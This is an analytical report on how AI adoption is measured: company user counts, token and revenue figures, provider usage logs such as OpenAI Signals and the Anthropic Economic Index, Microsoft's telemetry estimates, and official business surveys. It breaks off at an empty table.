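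Three days later, OpenAI announced that "our models now reach more than one billion active users". The company no longer specified weekly users, and the new figure covered more products. CTV News explained that it included all of OpenAI's AI products, among them Codex, which writes software, and ChatGPT Work, which can operate other applications.

ChatGPT may not have reached 1 billion weekly users until about September, although a reader who adds the July figure to the earlier series would conclude that it did so that month. Sacra, which researches private companies, cites an OpenAI product lead who said on 2 November that ChatGPT itself had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reports an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that the app reached 1 billion monthly users in May.

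Merging the products added little to the total. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) put Codex and ChatGPT Work together at just over 35 million weekly users in late September, about 3% of 1.2 billion, and many of those people presumably also use ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was so close to a billion users in July that a small addition, or counting over a longer period, could have pushed the total past a billion.

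The user figures for Codex are a clearer case of a broken series. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex had more than 2 million weekly users. By September, the published figure was 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. An unknown part of this roughly seventeenfold increase came from adding ChatGPT Work, a product for general office work, so the two figures don't show how much use of Codex grew.

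OpenAI also changed how it counted developers. At the 2025 conference, Altman compared 2 million weekly developers in 2023 with 4 million who "have built with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). The second figure includes everyone who has ever built something, so it doesn't fall when developers stop. The audience would naturally conclude that the number had doubled, but these figures don't show how much the weekly number grew, and it may have hardly grown at all.

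Google kept reporting monthly users but became less precise. It gave a figure of 950 million on 22 July 2026, but on 11 August it said only that Gemini had passed 1 billion, as EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) points out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, repeated that milestone with its October results. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports the rise over the year, which implies about 650 million users in October 2025. Gemini added at least 50 million users between the July and August announcements, but the published figures don't show how many it added in the following eleven weeks, so they would not reveal a slowdown.

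| Date | Announced users | What the figure covers | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 800 million weekly | ChatGPT | Developer conference | Willison |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million monthly | Gemini app | Statement by Google's chief executive | EconoTimes |
| 31 July 2026 | More than 1 billion, no period given | All OpenAI products | Blog post | CTV News |
| 11 August 2026 | More than 1 billion monthly | Gemini app | Company post | EconoTimes |
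| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly | OpenAI's "collective" users | Developer conference | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | More than 1 billion monthly | Gemini app | Quarterly results | Rijo |
| 2 November 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly | ChatGPT | Remark by a product lead | Sacra |

Apart from quarterly results, companies choose when to announce these figures, and they tend to choose days when they have something to promote. OpenAI announced its one-billion figure the day after it cut the price of one model by 80%.

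### Tokens measure work done by models

Tokens are often short words or parts of longer ones, and providers bill developers for them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for its GPT-5.6 Luna model after the July price cut. Because customers pay by the token, a provider has to count tokens more carefully than users. However, the number of tokens is a poor measure of the number of people using a model.

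Suppose someone asks a 50-token question and gets a 200-token answer, for a total of 250 tokens. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user typically doesn't see most of that text. If the reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, the total is 2,250, nine times as many for the same person and question.

Agents raise the token count further because they call the model repeatedly without anyone typing, and each call usually includes the text of the earlier steps. If an agent makes 20 calls, and the text it sends starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each time, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens to finish one task for one user. Doubling the number of calls would nearly quadruple the total.

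In the post announcing the billion users, OpenAI wrote that agentic work through Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens models generated for its staff each week. The other 0.2% included ordinary chatbot questions, so the total would have barely changed if every employee had stopped chatting with ChatGPT.

Announced token counts have risen quickly. OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to more than 15 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo reports nearly 32 billion a minute for Google in October 2026, up 40% in three months. Some of that growth surely reflects new customers and heavier use, but prices matter too, since the same budget buys five times as many tokens after an 80% cut. Google's larger number does not show that it has overtaken OpenAI, because the figures are months apart and different companies' models can split the same sentence into different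 numbers of tokens.

Dividing these token counts by the user counts wouldn't show how heavily people use AI, because the tokens passed through the API while most of the users were in the companies' own apps. The choice of time unit also affects how impressive a figure sounds. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute is the same rate as about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

### Annualised revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, because somebody has to pay. But AI companies that don't yet file public accounts often announce annualised revenue, or run rate, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. According to an unnamed source in a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Multiplying by 13 is reasonable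 because 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days.

Anthropic gave its run rate as $14 billion when it raised money in February 2026 and $47 billion when it raised more in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which puts actual first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. That is equivalent to about $46 billion a year, so the run rate announced in May fairly described Anthropic's sales at the time.

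The $47 billion that Anthropic announced was a poor guide to how much it had sold in a year. Later accounts, summarised by Sacra, imply revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, so four months after the announcement the company had still not taken in $47 billion in any twelve-month period. As a forecast, the number looks too low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual pace of $67 billion, though growth had slowed from about 140% between the first and second quarters to about 45% between the second and third. Multiplying one month's revenue by twelve assumes no growth, so the forecast is too low when sales are rising and too high if customers cut back. Fortune (2026) sensibly called the $47 billion "no guarantee of the future".

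Revenue is also a weak measure of diffusion because a small share of customers provides most of it. According to Sacra's summary, 11,900 Anthropic customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. They brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each. The remaining customers, roughly 40 million of them, spent an average of about $230 each. If the large customers had doubled their spending, Anthropic's revenue would have risen by nearly three-quarters with no new customers.

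### What a stock-market filing changes

These details are public because Anthropic wants to sell shares. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before a public offering. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts Anthropic's listing as the year's second giant AI listing, after SpaceX's in June.

Under US securities law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement or an annual report. But the SEC does not vouch for the numbers, and the cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Auditors must check the annual accounts in such a filing, but figures for part of a year, such as Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, may be unaudited.

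Even so, the filing made Anthropic's revenue far easier to compare with other companies', because accounting rules govern what a company can count as revenue and when. It also disclosed facts that a company would be unlikely to volunteer. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

The first version of the filing included accounts only to the end of June, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weaker third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, since the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing and accounts of that standard take time to prepare. An amendment one week later, on 2 November, added accounts to the end of September, whereas a company that publishes only by choice could have withheld them indefinitely.

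This system does much less for user counts. Accounting rules don't define an active user, and auditors don't normally check the number. SEC guidance from 2020 does ask companies that use such measures in their filings to define them, explain how they calculate them and disclose important changes of method. A company that followed it would have to explain a change like the one OpenAI made in July, but OpenAI has no listed shares, and Altman said in September that he had no timeline for an offering. Alphabet is listed and is accountable to investors for what it tells them about Gemini, but "more than 1 billion" is accurate whether the true figure is 1.01 billion or 1.3 billion.

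## Usage reports drawn from the providers' own logs

A count of users doesn't show what they use AI for. To find out, Anthropic and OpenAI sample the conversations stored on their own servers, analyse them, and publish the results in regular usage reports. Microsoft's reports instead draw on records of which AI websites and apps people open on Windows computers. They cover rival companies' chatbots as well as Microsoft's own, but don't show what anyone typed.

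### From a conversation to a percentage

According to the documentation for Signals, OpenAI's data series, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages for each month and removes names and other identifying details. A language model then labels each message using a fixed set of questions, with the conversation before it as context. The researchers see the labels but never the messages, an approach called privacy-preserving classification.

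In one classification, OpenAI has a model label the user's last message 1 if it seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment" and 0 if it doesn't. OpenAI gives the model two examples. A request to rewrite an HR complaint counts as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples doesn't. The model has no "unclear" option, so it must still choose 1 or 0 when someone asks for a politer version of an email and nothing shows who the email is for.

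OpenAI uses other questions to sort messages by topic and match them to work activities in O*NET. It then adds up the labels to get figures such as the share of September's messages that concern work. It merges rare activities into an "other" category so that a handful of people can't stand out, and it adds random noise to the totals.

The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the published figures would look nearly the same without any one message. OpenAI bases the amount of noise on the most that a single message could change the whole set of tables. A message can affect one cell in each of 21 tables, with a weight of at most 1.5, so the largest combined change is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. Noise scaled to that number barely changes a share based on 100,000 messages, but it could distort one based on only a few dozen.

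Sampling error is also small, at least for worldwide figures. In a random sample of 100,000 messages, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. For a US state with 500 messages in the sample, the margin would be about 4 points.

Classifier errors are a bigger worry, because a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Suppose 30% of messages really concern work, and the model correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 10% of the other messages as work. The reported share will be 27% + 7% = 34%, whether the model classifies a thousand messages or a billion. If the company later switches to a better model, the reported share will fall even if usage hasn't changed.

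Usage shares also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI classifies single messages, while Anthropic classifies whole conversations. Anthropic found that when people write a blog post with Claude in the ordinary chat window or in Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds. If someone writes one post of that length for work and then asks two quick personal questions in separate conversations, work accounts for 87% of their 15 messages but one third of their conversations.

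### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic started its Economic Index in February 2025 by matching conversations with Claude to occupational tasks, and updated it in March. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) added comparisons between countries and a first analysis of how businesses use Claude through the API.

Anthropic (2026) published the fourth edition in January and introduced five measures it calls primitives: the complexity of the task, the skill involved, the purpose (work, education or personal), how much freedom the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeds. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), the sample was about a million conversations and a million API transcripts from November 2025.

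Claude produces all five measures by answering questions about the transcripts. This is reasonable for purpose or complexity, but less so for success, because Claude is grading its own work. If a user discovers the next day that the code doesn't run, the transcript won't show it, and productivity projections that rely on this measure have the same problem.

The fifth edition, in March 2026, used conversations from 5 to 12 February, and every earlier edition had also relied on about a week of data. The June 2026 edition used a continuous sample instead, which shows how much usage can vary with the date. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A report based on that week would have made tax advice look like a much more common use of AI than a report based on a week in May. Differences between the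 earlier editions may therefore partly reflect which weeks Anthropic chose.

In the continuous data, personal use makes up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

A new classifier in the June edition labels what each conversation produces. It found an identifiable output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth, but these figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's appendix lists other changes in method, so comparisons with earlier editions should be made with care.

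Anthropic also reports that a typical work conversation involving tasks from the best-paid third of occupations uses about twice as many tokens as one involving tasks from the worst-paid third. The wages are those of the occupation that normally does the task. The user may have a different job, so the finding does not show that highly paid people use more tokens.

The survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 shows how large this mismatch can be. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, yet management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Presumably the managers were mostly using Claude to write, analyse or program, and their conversations counted towards other occupations. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* identifies occupations more directly, using the job roles that people enter when they sign up for ChatGPT Business, although it has to exclude everyone who leaves them blank.

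Anthropic built the survey sample by contacting a random selection of Claude users, linking their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June, and dropping anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 9,700 people remained. Only 12% were women, and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents do not represent the general population.

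This skew limits what we can learn from the answers. For example, 86% of respondents said that AI made them faster, but people who had tried Claude and found it useless would mostly have stopped using it, and so couldn't be in the sample. Giving more weight to the 1,200 or so women would correct the balance of the sexes, but those former users would still be missing. The respondents who handed over whole tasks most often were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic checked whether this was because early enthusiasts delegate more, and found that the pattern held among people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time. Anthropic still can't rule out that optimists are more willing to delegate.

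### OpenAI's study and the Signals releases

The largest early study of ChatGPT was *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI's economists wrote in 2025 with David Deming, a labour economist at Harvard. It covered about 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. The researchers left out company accounts, logged-out users, people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and anyone OpenAI had banned. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that ChatGPT use was "more wholesome and practical than I expected", but leaving out banned users presumably made it look more wholesome.

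Gizmodo reported the study's most striking result, that work fell from about 47% of messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of work messages still more than tripled over the period, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, but other messages grew about eightfold. If we start with 47 work messages and 53 others, multiplying by 3.4 and 8 gives about 160 and 424, so work makes up 27% of the total.

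OpenAI continued the work in 2026 under the name Signals. The first release covered data through December 2025 and showed the work share of consumer ChatGPT use falling steadily, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*. For the next quarter, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives no figure for the work share and describes the balance between work and other uses as "in line with past trends". Given the earlier decline, the work share presumably fell again, though a casual reader might well conclude that it was stable.

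*From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, was OpenAI's first release of country-by-country data on how people use ChatGPT. It presents AI use as shifting from asking questions to getting tasks done. Its main supporting statistic is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT perform a task or create something at work as outside work. Because this compares two settings, it doesn't show whether use has changed over time.

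The unit has also varied. Most Signals figures are shares of messages, but OpenAI used shares of active users for a release in mid-2026. A group can make up half of the users but send a third of the messages, so anyone who combined the releases could mistake the difference between the two shares for growth.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, extends the series to September 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, and leaves out company accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

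### When work moves to a company account

Leaving out company accounts makes the measured work share too low, and can also make it fall while people use AI for work as much as before. Suppose people send 100 messages from personal accounts, 40 of them for work. Their employers then buy company accounts, and 10 of the work messages move there. The personal accounts now have 90 messages, 30 of them for work, so the measured work share drops from 40% to 33% even though people still send 40 work messages in total.

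Axios notes that people who used personal accounts for work often persuaded their companies to pay for enterprise ones. It warns that if work makes up a smaller share of use on personal accounts, OpenAI could gain fewer such customers in future. But that share would also fall if OpenAI were winning these customers quickly, because their employees' work use would move to enterprise accounts.

Migration probably explains only part of the drop in work's share from 47% to 27%, and the rest reflects real growth in the share of personal use. In the calculation above, non-work messages grew eightfold, from 53 to 424, so work messages would have had to grow from 47 to 376 to keep their 47% share. Only 160 were on personal accounts, so company accounts would have needed at least 216, which seems like a lot for mid-2025. Outsiders can't check this with Signals, because combining the two kinds of account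 requires the number of messages on each, and the individual data contain only shares and rankings.

ChatGPT's logs may also understate how much people use AI for programming. Only 4.2% of the messages in the 2025 study concerned programming, but Kobie, in *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, points out that many programmers may use dedicated tools such as GitHub Copilot or have Enterprise accounts. As more programmers switch to coding agents, ChatGPT's messages could include less programming even as AI does more of it.

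### How Microsoft estimates national shares

Microsoft's headline measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. Misra and colleagues calculate it, roughly, by multiplying three numbers: the share of Windows users who use AI, the share of the population with a desktop device, and a factor for mobile phones.

The first number comes from Windows computers whose owners allow them to send diagnostic data. Microsoft looks for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. It excludes people with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month, since someone who rarely turns on a computer may well use AI elsewhere. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to all tracked activity. The newsletter AIport misreads it as 90 minutes on AI services and objects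 to it on that basis.

In some countries, particularly in Europe, most users refuse to share diagnostic data. When a country's sharing rate is below the global average, Microsoft blends the country's result with the worldwide one. For example, if the sharing rate is half the global average, and 40% of the users who share data use AI compared with 16% worldwide, Microsoft uses the midpoint, 28%. This limits the effect of a poor sample, but it makes countries look more alike than they are.

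For the second number, Microsoft estimates devices per working-age person and rescales the estimates so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. A country halfway between them gets 0.55, regardless of what share of its people own a computer.

To estimate AI use on phones, Microsoft assumes that it is split between mobile and desktop in the same way as web traffic. Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI and its desktop factor is 0.5, so 15% of the population uses AI on a desktop. If the mobile factor is 1.2, then 18% (15% × 1.2) use it on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, Microsoft assumes that the two groups overlap only by chance (0.15 × 0.18 = 2.7%), which gives a total of 15% + 18% − 2.7% = 30.3%. But someone who uses ChatGPT on a desktop is surely more likely than average to use it on a phone too. If every desktop user did,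 the total would be only 18%. Misra and colleagues expect the overestimate to be slight, but in this example the assumption could change the estimate by more than AI use changes in a typical year.

Countries with little data get a regional average. In the first quarter of 2026, Nigeria, Guinea-Bissau and ten other West African countries all had a share of exactly 10.1%.

The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the second quarter, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" are Microsoft's groupings of richer and poorer economies.

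| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Growth may not have slowed in the second quarter of 2026, even though the world figure rose by only 1 percentage point after a rise of 1.5 in the first quarter. Microsoft had just switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures. If each figure is an average for its period, the first rise covers four and a half months, from the middle of the second half of 2025 to the middle of the first quarter, and the second rise covers three. Both work out to about a third of a point per month.

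### Why the figure for China is so low

Microsoft put AI use in China at 15.4% for the first half of 2025 and 16.3% for the second half. The official figure was 36.5%, or 515 million people, in June, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), and 42.8% in December, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

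The gap is even wider in numbers of people, because the official percentages are shares of the whole population rather than the working-age population. Misra and colleagues equate a 20% share with about 195 million Chinese users, which implies a working-age population of about 975 million. A 16.3% share would therefore be about 160 million users, compared with the official figure of 602 million.

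Much of the difference probably comes from what Microsoft tracks. Its list includes DeepSeek and chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba but leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, which AIport describes as the market leader, with more than 100 million users a day. This would also explain why Microsoft gave DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market. AIport adds that many Chinese people use AI inside other apps, such as the Yuanbao assistant in WeChat, which Microsoft doesn't track either. When people use a VPN to reach a foreign chatbot, Microsoft may count them in the wrong country.

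Microsoft acknowledges that its data for China, Russia and Iran are limited. These limits can distort trends as well as levels, just as company accounts do for ChatGPT. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption in China rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while its world estimate rose by 1.5. Chinese adoption may have stalled, or users may have moved from DeepSeek to apps that Microsoft can't see.

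The official figure has weaknesses too. It relies on self-reports from a survey that, according to AI News, covered 30,000 people. The report counts AI-assisted search and smart devices among the common applications, so some respondents may use AI only as a feature of another product. The government also wants AI to spread, which gives an official agency some reason to prefer a broad definition. Still, it would take a lot of overcounting to turn 160 million users into 602 million.

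China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so the choice of estimate for China affects the global total. Replacing 16.3% with 42.8% would raise Microsoft's world figure for late 2025 by about 5 points, more than that figure rose between early 2025 and mid-2026.

### The same question, put to all three

OpenAI and Anthropic give very different figures for how much AI use is for work, and Microsoft gives no figure.

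| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 27% of messages, mid-2025 | At most about 65% of weekday conversations, spring 2026 | No figure |
| Programming | 4.2% of messages, 2025 study | About 30% of usage, including other computing and mathematical tasks | No share |
| Women | More than half of users whose names suggest a gender | 12% of survey respondents | No figure |
| Gap between richer and poorer countries | Narrowing | No figure in the June 2026 edition | Widening |

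Anthropic's 65% covers all use that isn't personal, including students' coursework, which OpenAI's classifier would mostly count as not work. The two companies also use different units, and their figures are nearly a year apart. The difference in users probably matters more, since Claude is popular with programmers and ChatGPT is closer to a mass-market product. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much AI use in general is for work, and an average of the two would be no better, because nobody outside the companies knows how to weight them.

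In August 2026 OpenAI announced that the adoption gap between richer and poorer countries was closing, but in September Microsoft reported that it was widening. Both can be right because they measure the gap differently. OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, and several countries in Latin America and Africa had climbed the ranking. Microsoft subtracts the adoption rate in the Global South from the rate in the Global North, and that difference rose from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points in the second quarter.

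The comparison between North and South also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to where each group started. Microsoft's report on the first quarter states that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North, by 2.8 percentage points against 1.3 in the South. In relative terms, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, a much smaller difference. In the second quarter, relative growth was about 5% in both.

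### What outsiders can check

Despite these problems, usage logs record details that no survey could capture. Few people could say how many rounds it took them to write a blog post last month, or at what hour they asked for a recipe. Logs also show changes quickly. Misra and colleagues saw Chinese use jump after DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025. Their method also gives at least a rough figure for many countries where nobody has run a comparable survey.

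Some results can be checked against outside facts. Anthropic's classifier showed that tax questions peaked on the two days before the American deadline expired and dropped sharply on 16 April, and that requests for recipes peaked at about 6 p.m. local time. A classifier that assigned topics badly probably wouldn't produce these patterns, so they are decent evidence that it can track changes in a topic. They don't show that it gets the level right, since a classifier that missed half of all tax questions would show the same peak.

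The results also don't always help a company's marketing. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that the ChatGPT study wasn't a very good story for people who predict huge productivity gains.

Publishers still choose which questions to answer. The first Signals release contained 16 data files covering subjects such as conversation topics, age groups, countries, subscription plans and work activities, but none covered wrong answers, refused requests or harm. OpenAI has good reason not to expose individual users, but publishing the monthly share of messages in which users complain about a mistake would expose no one.

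Outside researchers can download a fair amount of usage data. Anyone may use, share and adapt the data in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) if they give credit. Microsoft publishes its national shares as an open dataset, and Anthropic releases monthly totals for its apps and for the API traffic that comes to it directly. None of these releases includes the underlying conversations or telemetry. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations a company bases on its published shares, but they can't draw a new sample or find out how often the classifier was wrong.

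Because OpenAI published the exact wording of its questions, anyone can have a language model answer them about a public collection of conversations and compare the answers with human judgements. This usefully tests the questions, but the people in a public collection agreed to share their chats and may write differently from other users. Researchers can get closer to the logs by working with a company, as Deming did and still does as a Signals author, but they need the company's agreement and still see only the classifier's labels.

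Companies could allow independent checks without showing anyone the logs. Outside researchers could write their own questions, and the company could run them on the same sample and publish the answers, whatever they are. Each extra table would need a little more noise to protect users' privacy, but the researchers would learn no more about any individual than OpenAI's own economists do now.

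## Surveys and payment records that do not depend on AI companies

A statistical office does not need help from OpenAI or Anthropic to ask businesses whether they use AI. The largest such survey is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has covered AI since September 2023. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million employers, split into six groups. Each group gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks, so about 200,000 businesses receive it every two weeks.

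The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer it. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 20,000 businesses responded per round in late 2025, or one in ten of those asked. The Bureau gives more weight to businesses in the states, industries and size groups that reply less often, but this can't correct for differences between firms in the same group. If 20% of firms used AI and those firms were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up a third of the replies. The real bias is probably much smaller, because only a couple of the 24 questions concern AI, and few firms would decide whether to reply based on those.

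The measured adoption rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The denominator includes firms that answer "do not know". They made up about a tenth of respondents at the end of 2025, when the adoption rate was 18%. Excluding them would raise the rate to 20%, and if all of them used AI, it would be 28%.

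### The change of question in November 2025

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, replacing "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions", because some firms that used AI had been answering no. In interviews, some respondents said they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others said no at first and then mentioned using AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these findings from the Bureau's own document.

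Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17% when the survey changed its wording. The last round with the old wording and the first with the new were about eight weeks apart because a government shutdown stopped the survey in between. Under the old wording, adoption had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or a little over half a point every eight weeks. At that rate, more than nine-tenths of the jump came from the new wording.

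Allen reports that with the new question, measured adoption rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services, which include law and consulting. This makes sense because a law firm can describe almost anything it does as producing a service, while a manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements would have answered no to the old question.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, supports the Census Bureau's change to its survey question but spoke to a Census economist who had opposed it because it ended the series that began in 2023. The Bureau could have avoided the break by asking half the businesses in one round the old question and the other half the new one, which would have given researchers an overlap like the one in the Danish ship records.

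Less than a year later, the question changed again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that since 19 October the survey question has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name. The question's examples have also changed since late 2025 and now include marketing and coding, which might lead more firms to say yes.

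Measured adoption was 24.6% before this change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it. With 20,000 responses, chance can move the figure by about half a point, so the new name seems to have made little difference. An unfamiliar term may also have made some firms less likely to report adoption while the new examples made others more likely to.

### Why economists expected 34%

Eurostat coordinates Europe's main source, a yearly survey of firms with at least 10 employees. Firms report whether they use any of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, for any purpose. In 2025, 20% of firms did, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021, according to the Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The rate ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Finland's rate has since risen 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises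 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

In the European survey, about 21% of the EU firms that used AI used it in production and 35% in marketing or sales. On average across Europe, about five times as many firms used AI for some purpose as used it in production. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to the United States, where about 7% of firms reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used it for some purpose. By October the American production figure had reached 10%, which would imply that about 45% of firms used AI for some purpose, but only 17% reported using it when asked the new question.

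The economists suspect that the European list of technologies accounts for much of the gap. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember a tool that the word "AI" alone didn't bring to mind. Two longer sets of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey found higher rates, which supports this. Leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees makes little difference to the gap. The American question also covers only the last two weeks, so it misses firms that use AI once a month.

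The projection may also have been too high, because "production" probably doesn't mean the same thing in the two surveys. If 10% of American firms used AI in production and 17% used it at all, nearly 60% of the firms using AI used it in production, almost three times the European share. American service firms may have counted their ordinary work as producing services, while European ones took "production processes" to mean something closer to manufacturing. Multiplying the American figure by the European ratio would then overstate total use.

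### How low figures became slow diffusion

Before the question changed, 5% to 7% of firms in the Census survey reported using AI, while 35% to 40% of workers reported using it on the job. Several early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and tried to explain why workers were so far ahead and what that meant for productivity. According to the St. Louis Fed, most of the gap came from the Census survey's narrow question.

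Investors also read too much into the survey. In September 2025, Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of the Census figures titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed that adoption among firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12%. The drop may have been chance, because only about 2% of responses, roughly 440 per round, come from firms of that size, and their line changed the most of the seven on the chart. Willison updated the chart and found that under the survey's new wording, these firms' adoption rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

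Whether diffusion is slow also depends on the comparison. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, called AI adoption "quite low" in many industries even after the survey question changed. But AI's spread looks fairly quick compared with his historical examples. The share of employed American adults who used a computer at work took 13 years to rise from about 25% to 50%. Measured AI adoption among firms rose by more than 40% in the first eleven months of the new series, although about three-quarters of firms still don't report using it.

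Firms have become better at predicting their AI use. The survey asks whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the answers with later use. As TechInformed reports, firms in late 2023 expected adoption to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. This close match doesn't show that 21% is the true level, because a firm that misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it both times.

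Official figures therefore misled economists for about two years, at least as badly as a company's user count could have. But the exact question was public, so other researchers could compare it with the European one and work out what it missed. The Bureau also published both wordings and its reasons for the change, although it announced the change on 3 December, two weeks after it began using the new question. When OpenAI changed its user count in July 2026, readers had to notice for themselves that it had dropped the word "weekly".

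Published survey questions also help readers catch mistakes in how others report the results. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) opens by stating that 57% of Americans have used AI tools. The figure comes from a Census survey that asked whether anyone in the household had used AI, so the share of individuals is presumably lower. Official statistics can also be slow. The Census Bureau collected these answers in June 2025 and released them in April 2026.

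### Firms, workers and executives

Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed American workers about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. In November 2025, 41% said they used it for their job. The same month, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The Census survey's figure was 18%.

Much of the difference comes from counting firms rather than workers. According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. In an economy with 99 firms of 10 workers each and one firm of 1,000, if only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms have adopted it, but about half of all workers are at a firm that has.

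*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports results from extra AI questions in the Census survey, both per firm and weighted by employment. Weighting raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. That closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
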